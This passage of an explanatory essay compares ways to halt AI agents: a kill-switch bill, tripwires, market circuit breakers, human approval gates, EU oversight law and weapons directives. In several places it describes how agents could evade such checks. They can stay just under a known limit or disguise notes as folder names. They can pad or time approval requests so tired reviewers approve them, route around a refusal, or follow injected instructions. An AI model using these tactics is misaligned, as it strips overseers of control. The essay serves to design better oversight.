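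Slowing an agent to one action every 100 seconds cuts its actions by 90%, but the agent may take the change as a sign that a shutdown is coming. The company would also have to notify users of an order where practicable, and doing so before the shutdown could warn the system.

The bill sets no deadline in hours for carrying out an order. The company would have to preserve its records, notify users and confirm that it had complied "as soon as practicable". It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

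An order would probably come too late to stop a fast system from doing harm, because the government can't issue one until after an incident. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and in that time one agent could take almost 130,000 actions at the rate used above. A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would at least let the government act before the harm was done.

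In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use a kill-switch law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the minimum the law required, that officials could abuse the power it gave them over information technology, and that American developers would fall behind foreign ones that the law doesn't reach.

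Thierer seems right about the speed of government orders, but the requirement on companies could still be valuable, because a company that has built a way to stop its system can use it without waiting for Washington. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies can stop their systems (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

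A switch that can't single out the right users also cuts off other users. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month.

The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes events during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

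In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

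## Can a tripwire reply on people's behalf?

A government or a manager can order an AI system to stop only after somebody notices a problem. With a tripwire, people choose a condition in advance, such as an AI agent trying to delete a backup, and a machine halts the agent as soon as it detects the attempt, without waiting for a person to notice.

People who set a tripwire move first, because they choose its rule before the AI system acts and can't revise it during the exchange. They also move second, because the tripwire responds to what the system does. In matching pennies, even a slow person could build a device that watches the AI system's coin and copies it within a millisecond, before the system could respond. The firm with the committed pricing rule had the same kind of advantage, but here the slower side owns the fast program.

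A tripwire that takes time *m* to detect and stop a move works whenever *v* + *m* ≤ *s*, regardless of the person's reaction delay. In the shutdown example, a tripwire would remove the time a person spends noticing, deciding and giving the order. That cuts the delay to 61 seconds, during which an agent could take six actions, down from 936 over the full delay.

But the device responds only to moves that its builder thought of. If the AI system puts down a button instead of a penny, the device does nothing. Similarly, a rule that halted agents for leaving each other notes in files would have missed OpenAI's agents once they began writing notes as folder names. A tripwire is a follower's plan that people write beforehand. It guarantees safety only if it can detect every harmful action open to the AI system and stop it before settlement.

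### From Berlin to AI

Military strategists used the word "tripwire" before AI researchers did. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling discussed the about 7,000 American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War. They couldn't have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed many of them, and Schelling argued that the United States could not then have stayed out of the fighting. That left the decision about war to the Soviet Union.

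*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) disputes this, arguing that such small deployments don't deter aggression. Soviet forces never attacked West Berlin, but that alone doesn't show that the garrison deterred them.

Governments also write down responses in advance. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) gives the example of DEFCON, the US alert system that links each level of threat to particular military preparations. The paper suggests that automated algorithms could also commit a state to a response.

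The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word "tripwire" to AI in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary for a reading group, Bostrom's tripwires test an AI system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. People might combine them with "honey pots", which tempt a badly behaved system into revealing itself.

Schelling's tripwire has to be visible to deter anyone, while Bostrom's has to be hidden so that it catches a system behaving as it would if nobody were checking. The Berlin garrison couldn't stop an attack, only make it worse for the attacker, whereas a halt can stop a harmful action outright. This difference matters if threats don't work on AI systems, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an uncontrolled AI system is unlikely to share the incentives that make deterrence work on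 people. A halt that takes effect in time works even on a system that doesn't mind being halted.

Some writers use the word more loosely. In Carnegie Endowment (2024), a tripwire is a dangerous AI ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a chemical weapon, that triggers a developer's commitment to take precautions. People still have to test for the ability and carry out the response, so this kind of tripwire doesn't make the response any faster.

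### Should the AI system know where the wire is?

An AI system that wants to keep running has a reason to avoid a halt it knows about. But if it knows the threshold, it also knows how much it can get away with. Schelling called staying just below a threshold "salami tactics" and said a child must have invented it. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts both feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade. Slack concluded in a dissertation on military tripwires that they make conventional war less likely, but that determined attackers still pursue territory by means that don't trip the wire.

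Suppose a tripwire halts a purchasing agent if it spends more than £10,000 in a day. If the agent has a goal of its own that money would help it achieve, it can misspend £9,999 every day without triggering the tripwire.

The company could keep the limit secret. The agent then wouldn't know where to stop, but it would also have less reason to hold back, especially if it didn't know there was a limit. Such secrets may be hard to keep. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that developers currently train AI systems on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour.

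A better option may be to publish the odds and hide the result, as in matching pennies. The company announces that it will draw a secret limit each morning, with every amount between zero and £10,000 equally likely. It holds all payments until evening and cancels them if the agent has gone over. An agent that tries to misspend *x* pounds succeeds with probability 1 − *x*/10,000, so its average gain is

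*x*(1 − *x*/10,000)

The agent's average gain is largest at *x* = 5,000, where it is £2,500 instead of nearly £10,000. If the agent also loses something it values at £10,000 or more when it is halted, its best choice is to misspend nothing. Schelling similarly suggested that countries without reliable trip-wires might manage with "an occasional booby trap placed at random". The drawback is that halts also interrupt honest work. On a day when the agent properly needs to spend £3,000, it has a 30% chance of being halted.

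A tripwire can also make an AI system hurry. Schelling noted that "one more step and I shoot" is a deterrent only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. A system that expects to be halted soon whatever it does has no reason to behave well, and some reason to do as much as it can before the halt.

One proposal is to give the AI system a reason to trip the wire itself. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving a system the goal of being shut down, with barriers that people remove once it has finished its tasks. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the example of a public website that shuts the system down after a single visit. A system that gained unrestricted access to the web should then go straight to that site and do nothing else, and it would have no reason to hide its new access.

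Conitzer also lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might do damage to make sure it stayed off, or training might give it a different goal from the intended one. Developers would still have to foresee each dangerous ability and connect it to a way of shutting down.

### The five-second pause

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic halts for years, so they provide the best evidence on how such rules work. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered almost as fast. According to MacKenzie's *The Five-Second Pause*, the fall began in futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index.

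| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investment firm's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | Fast trading programs, which have been buying them, start to sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast programs trade over 27,000 contracts but together buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover |
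| 2:51 | The investment firm's program stops selling |

The exchange's rule concerned stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a preset level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. According to IFM (2011), the exchange's computers pause trading when such a cascade would carry the price below an acceptable range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but couldn't complete a trade. Trading paused exactly when the contract was at its lowest price of the day.

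CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by US futures and securities regulators, treats the five-second pause as a success. In a passage reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators' staff wrote that a pause can give people time to rethink and algorithms time to reset. A person can enter an order in five seconds but has little time to rethink anything.

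This was a single event that nobody can rerun without the pause, and the price might have turned anyway once it was low enough to attract buyers. But the recovery began before the original seller stopped. Its program kept selling for more than five minutes as the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues also found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active fast traders didn't change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The pause therefore seems the most likely explanation for when the recovery began.

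Automatic stops did harm elsewhere on the same afternoon. The exchange had paused only the futures, but in the stock market many firms had set their systems to stop trading after unusually large price movements, and staff at others pressed stop buttons. Each stop protected the firm that made it, but together they removed most of the standing offers to buy or sell some shares. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40.50 to one cent, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's rose from about $33 to $99,999.99. Regulators and exchanges responded with a pilot scheme that pauses trading in a share across all US markets at once. Companies that rely on one another's AI agents might need similar coordination, since a halt at one company could leave the others' agents working with missing information.

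### Four days in China

Traders couldn't see one another's stop orders, so they probably didn't know how close the Chicago exchange was to a pause. In China, everyone knew the thresholds. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, explains that from the start of 2016 a circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%.

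On 4 January, the first trading day, trading stopped at about 1:13 p.m. after a 5% fall, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). When trading resumed, prices plunged to the second threshold and the market closed early. On 7 January, it closed after 13 minutes of trading. The government suspended the rule that evening, making it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

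Investors quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the thresholds were too low and too close together. After a 5% fall halted trading, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to sell at once, because they knew the market would close if prices fell another two percentage points. Their sales brought the closure nearer. A spokesman for the regulator said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Investors were also worried about China's economy that week, so prices might have fallen a long way without the breaker.

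### Do prices rush towards a visible limit?

Economists call this tendency the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a breaker, as MIT Sloan explains. When the price in the model neared the threshold, trading surged and prices swung much more widely, which made a halt more likely. The researchers found support for these predictions in real trading data.

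Many earlier studies looked at price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price but let trading continue within the limit. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews some of these studies and finds no consensus.

| Data | What prices did near the limits |
|---|---|
| 345 Taiwanese shares at five-minute intervals, January 1998 to March 1999 | Sped up towards the upper limit, with weak evidence of the same at the lower one |
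| 439 Taiwanese shares, transactions in 2000 | Sped up towards both limits |
| Treasury bond futures | Tended to turn back |

*An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) also cites a study by Zhang and Zhu in which prices rose quickly towards the upper price limit but slowed down near the lower one.

Research on the Chinese breaker mostly supports its critics. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit their individual price ceilings during the market's collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings rose sixfold when the index came within about 3% of triggering a market-wide halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts on 4 and 7 January contributed to volatility and delayed the adjustment of prices. But the first study covered only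 a few shares and the second only two days of panic, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from the effect of the panic. The magnet effect is probably real in some markets, but it doesn't appear everywhere, and nobody can predict how strong it will be.

How well a halt works may depend on its trigger and on what caused the fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows, in theory, that the effect is weaker if a halt depends on how much prices are swinging rather than on a particular price. Mizuta (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market and found that halts and price limits with the same settings worked about equally well. Halts did better only when erroneous orders in individual shares had caused the fall, which is mildly encouraging for using a tripwire to catch a malfunction like Knight Capital's.

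Traders rush partly because they expect others to, and a large group of AI agents might do the same, though a single AI system wouldn't. If a tripwire halts 1,000 agents once their combined spending reaches a daily limit, each agent has a reason to spend early, before the others use up the allowance. Giving each agent its own limit would remove that reason, but agents that cooperated could then spend up to 1,000 times that limit between them.

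### A hundred needless halts a day

A tripwire that checks everything will sometimes halt harmless work. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the tripwire wrongly objects to 0.01% of them:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 needless halts a day

The agents would run for about 14 minutes between halts. If each halt stopped all of them and staff needed ten minutes to check it, the agents would be idle about 41% of the time.

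Real dangers would be much rarer than false alarms. If one action in ten million is dangerous, one occurs every ten days of full operation, and the tripwire raises 1,000 false alarms in the same period. Even if it catches every dangerous action, only about one halt in 1,000 is justified.

The company could require two detectors to agree before a halt. If they make mistakes at the same rate but independently, the number of needless halts falls from 100 a day to one every 100 days. But an unusual, harmless action might well trigger both. The pair would also miss more dangerous actions, since two independent detectors that each catch 90% of them agree on only 81%.

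Halting only the agent that triggered the tripwire might be better. With 1,000 agents taking 1,000 actions a day each, an agent would stop needlessly about once every ten days and lose less than 0.1% of its time. Staff would still have nearly 17 hours of checking to do each day, and if the agents had all been working on a harmful project, the others could continue it. But the tripwire would interrupt so little work that the company could leave it switched on.

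### Who may restart the system?

The Chicago exchange restarted trading automatically after five seconds. This was reasonable because traders could enter new orders during the pause, so the market had changed by the time it reopened. If nothing changes while an AI agent is paused, it will probably try the same thing again when it restarts.

Staff who have lifted hundreds of halts without finding anything wrong may stop checking. If they approved every restart without checking, they would be right 99.9% of the time, but the tripwire would only cause short delays. An AI system that noticed this would have little reason to avoid a halt. It might even have a reason to cause harmless halts, to get staff to loosen the rule.

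Conitzer raises the same problem for systems that seek their own shutdown. If such a system switched itself off, its developers might study what had happened and find good reasons to continue. But if they immediately restarted it and made shutdown harder, the safeguard would have been pointless. Conitzer worries that developers might compete to take larger and larger risks in this way.

Schelling describes an extreme way to stop people from calling off a response. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise if an enemy attacked, even without an order from the government, and to assume that any order to stop was false. An enemy then had little to gain by pressuring ministers. But ministers also couldn't correct a mistake, so a rule like this is much better suited to responding to an invasion than to alerts from a detector that is wrong 100 times a day.

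A company could instead divide the decision to restart an agent. The staff who depend on the agent's work could restart it with fewer permissions, so that they wouldn't lose a whole day to a false alarm. Only someone with no stake in the deadline could restore the other permissions, after finding out what caused the halt. If the same false alarm recurred, that person could change the rule that triggered it and record the reason, so that staff would have fewer halts to lift.

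## Does requiring human approval give people the last move?

An approval gate is a rule that an action can't take effect until a person approves it. A company uses one when it restarts a halted agent only after a person agrees, and it can put the same rule on any other action. The AI system moves first by proposing an action, and the person moves second by approving or refusing it. But moving second helps the person only if they can see what they are approving, and the AI system may still have moves left after they refuse.

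### What happens if the person says nothing?

Suppose an AI agent wants to pay a £20,000 invoice, and the finance manager needs 40 seconds to check it. With an approval gate, the payment waits for those 40 seconds. With a veto window, the payment goes out unless the manager objects within a set time. If the window is 30 seconds, the money leaves before the manager has finished checking, and the agent's choice stands. With after-the-fact review, the agent pays at once and the manager checks later.

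| Arrangement | If the manager says nothing | When a "no" works |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The payment never goes out | Always |
| Veto window | The payment goes out when the window closes | Only if it comes before the window closes |
| After-the-fact review | The payment has already gone out | Only if the bank can still reverse the payment |

Only the approval gate delays settlement until the manager has answered. The manager is therefore alpha-effective, in the sense used earlier, for keeping the money in the account, because it stays there if the manager says nothing, whatever the agent proposes. With a veto window of length *w*, a manager who needs time *h* to respond has the same power only if *h* ≤ *w*.

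A review can work almost as well if the action is easy to undo. If the bank can recall a payment for a week, the review in effect gives people a week to veto it.

Requiring human approval pauses only the action awaiting approval. While a person reviews it, the agent can continue other work, and anyone attacking the company can continue the attack.

### Seeing the request but not the action

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. Requiring human approval gives overseers the power to intervene but does not provide the other three.

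Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example in which the reviewer doesn't know enough to judge a request. A user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

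The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests like this one, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
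| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers more information cut harmful approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Rearranging the same facts to show the consequence lowered them to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance. The extra information also took longer to read. A 30-second veto window would have been long enough for most decisions with the short description but too short for most decisions with the full log. A company that shows its reviewers more may therefore need to give them a longer window.

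Real prompts are often closer to the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt didn't show the user what would happen. For example, a user may see a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, so nobody was reviewing the actions.

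### The fifty-first prompt

The largest test of approval in practice comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what seemed to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

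An automatic check by an AI model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Of the 116 it missed, people caught six. Adding human review after the automatic check would therefore have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was deciding to replace most of its approval prompts with the automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues had nothing at stake either, and they still refused 45% of harmful requests with the shortest prompt. One likely reason for the difference is that half of their requests were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to real work.

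Other research also suggests that people stop reading permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users read the prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button to make them go away. After that, the actions the button covers run without approval, and people can only review them afterward, if anyone does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some of its actions without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often. The sample wasn't representative, but carelessness doesn't easily explain these results, since the 61% do check the code itself.

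Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an automated system get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it, and they lose track of what the system is doing. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an irony of automation because people end up least prepared for the rare cases in which they are needed most. Theirs is a position paper that reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the claim that supervisors pay less attention, but it happened within single sessions, so it isn't evidence that people lose skills over months or years.

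Even attentive reviewers can't keep up with many agents. A reviewer who takes 33.2 seconds per decision can make 108 decisions an hour without a break, while an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour. A company that required approval for every action would need more than three reviewers per agent, or about 3,300 for 1,000 agents. If it required approval for only 1% of actions, it would need 33 reviewers for those 1,000 agents. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

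### Who decides when to ask?

The AI system often chooses when to make a request, how to describe it, and how many others to send. If the catch rates from Anthropic's study held for a real agent, it would get a dangerous command approved about 83% of the time early in a session and 95% of the time after 50 prompts. An agent could therefore improve its chances by sending 50 harmless requests first. With a veto window, it could also send the request at three in the morning, when the reviewer is probably asleep.

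An agent might learn to do something like this without planning to deceive anyone. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the training would reward agents for writing them. Developers could test this hypothesis by checking whether an agent's summaries still match its records of what it did.

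A refusal isn't always the last move either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies them permission. This is useful if the person objected to one method, but not if they objected to the aim. Suppose a developer won't let an agent open a password file because they want to keep the agent out of the customer database. The agent might then find the same password in an old email, so the developer would have had the last move only on opening the file. To keep the agent out, the developer would have to refuse every route or remove the access they all depend on.

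An AI system may not ask for approval at all, and in the Oversight Game described earlier, the person couldn't correct a system that chose not to ask. An approval requirement is therefore more reliable if something outside the AI system enforces it, such as a bank that won't release a payment without the manager's code. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that recorded what an agent did rather than what it reported. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 requests that broke the rules. When it could block actions without a human reviewer, the share of harmful effects that went ahead fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

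### When is waiting worth it?

A gate pays when the harm that it prevents is greater than the harm done by waiting. If an action is a mistake with probability *p*, a reviewer catches mistakes with probability *q*, a mistake costs *H*, and waiting costs *D* on average, the gate is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database permanently because nobody seems to use it. One such deletion in 200 is a mistake that costs £1 million. Waiting a day for an answer costs £5 in storage and £50 in staff time. Even a tired reviewer who catches only 5% of mistakes saves the company

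1/200 × 0.05 × £1,000,000 = £250

on average, well over the £55 that the gate costs. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a harmless deletion, the company only pays for a little more storage.

Now suppose an AI system detects signs of an intruder on a server and wants to disconnect it. The signs are right 90% of the time. An intruder does £10,000 of damage a minute, the person on call takes 30 minutes to answer, and disconnecting a healthy server costs £20,000 in lost business. A perfect reviewer would prevent all the needless disconnections, which saves

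0.1 × £20,000 = £2,000

on average. But waiting gives a real intruder another half hour, which costs

0.9 × 30 × £10,000 = £270,000

The gate would be worthwhile only if fewer than one alert in 16 were real. If someone on duty could answer within a minute, that threshold would rise to two thirds. So a gate's value depends partly on how the company staffs it.

The company is better off letting the AI system disconnect the server immediately and having a person review the decision afterwards, since staff can easily reverse a mistaken disconnection. The deletion needs human approval first because nobody can undo it.

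### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

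For most systems, the oversight Article 14 requires is only an ability to intervene. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum time for objecting. It does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator might object to a stop button that always works too late. But a company could comply without giving anyone the last move on a particular decision.

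In one case, action must wait for human approval. If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. If both reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, each would catch 13.6% of errors, and together they would catch only about 25%, assuming they worked independently.

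These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those that identify people, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

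### Twenty seconds to stop a missile

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before switching a weapon on, so the directive doesn't require human approval or time for a veto before every shot.

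Its categories roughly match the arrangements above. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, which is similar to a gate. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but the operator can stop it. Other autonomous weapons need no human action after activation, though most need special approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

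The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems from that approval, including those that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 14 km away, flying at 700 metres a second. It will hit in 20 seconds, and the ship's gun has to start firing five seconds before that. An operator who needs ten seconds to check a target can approve one shot in time. If two missiles arrive together, the second approval comes after 20 seconds, as the second missile hits. An operator-supervised gun can fire at both straight away. The operator steps in only if it picks a wrong target, and may not be fast enough to stop it.

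These rules may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military had also revised its guidance on choosing targets in April. The guidance describes current systems, in which a human initiates actions, and expects future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, that is a move from a gate towards a veto. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

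### Slow the machines down, or set limits and let them act?

Some people would respond by improving the human decisions that AI systems wait for. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation, take enforced breaks, and swap tasks before they get tired. Companies could also plant known errors among the requests to see which reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic's study did. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen.

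In war, the case for waiting for human approval depends on how much harm a mistake can do. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons and begins with a 27-hour firefight that the writer's platoon fought in Afghanistan. A stronger argument is that a person who hesitates may prevent a killing that no later review could undo, and that a faulty program could repeat the same mistake across many weapons before anyone noticed. The argument can't depend on human judgment being reliable, because people make terrible mistakes too, as the title suggests.

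The other side would have people set limits in advance and let machines act within them. Claude Code now works this way by default on most of Anthropic's plans. An automatic check lets safe actions through, blocks risky ones, and is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Limits can also spare people many tiring prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that approving everything inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. People may also review broad plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests.

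For coding agents, the evidence favours this second approach, because the reviewers it replaces caught so little. But the limits fail if nobody foresaw a harmful action or if an agent learns what gets past the check. In tests, Anthropic's check missed 7% of attacks built to fool it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users may have little or no control over an AI reviewer, so the vendor may set the limits instead of the user.

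Competition also pushes people to remove approval gates. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. Part of that difference may exist because keener users adopted the check first, but a company that insists on approving everything will still worry about falling behind. The new US targeting guidance similarly states that the speed of future fighting and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was already setting deadlines for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

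Two rivals might both prefer that each keep requiring human approval, yet each may drop the requirement for fear that the other will. No one can slow down rival armies together the way a stock exchange can slow down all its traders. An agreement between the rivals would be hard to verify, because an operator who studies each target may leave the same record as one who presses "approve" without looking. The pressure to drop approval is weaker where a mistake mainly hurts whoever made it. For example, a company gains nothing from being faster than its competitors if its agent deletes its only customer database.

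The two sides partly agree. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues want limits on what agents may do without approval, along with automatic checks for things that need no human judgment. They disagree most about actions that are both urgent and irreversible, such as firing a weapon. Waiting for approval may take too long to save a ship under attack, but reviewing the decision afterward can't bring back an airliner mistaken for a missile. People can still decide beforehand where the weapon may fire and at what, or decide not to let it fire on its own at all.
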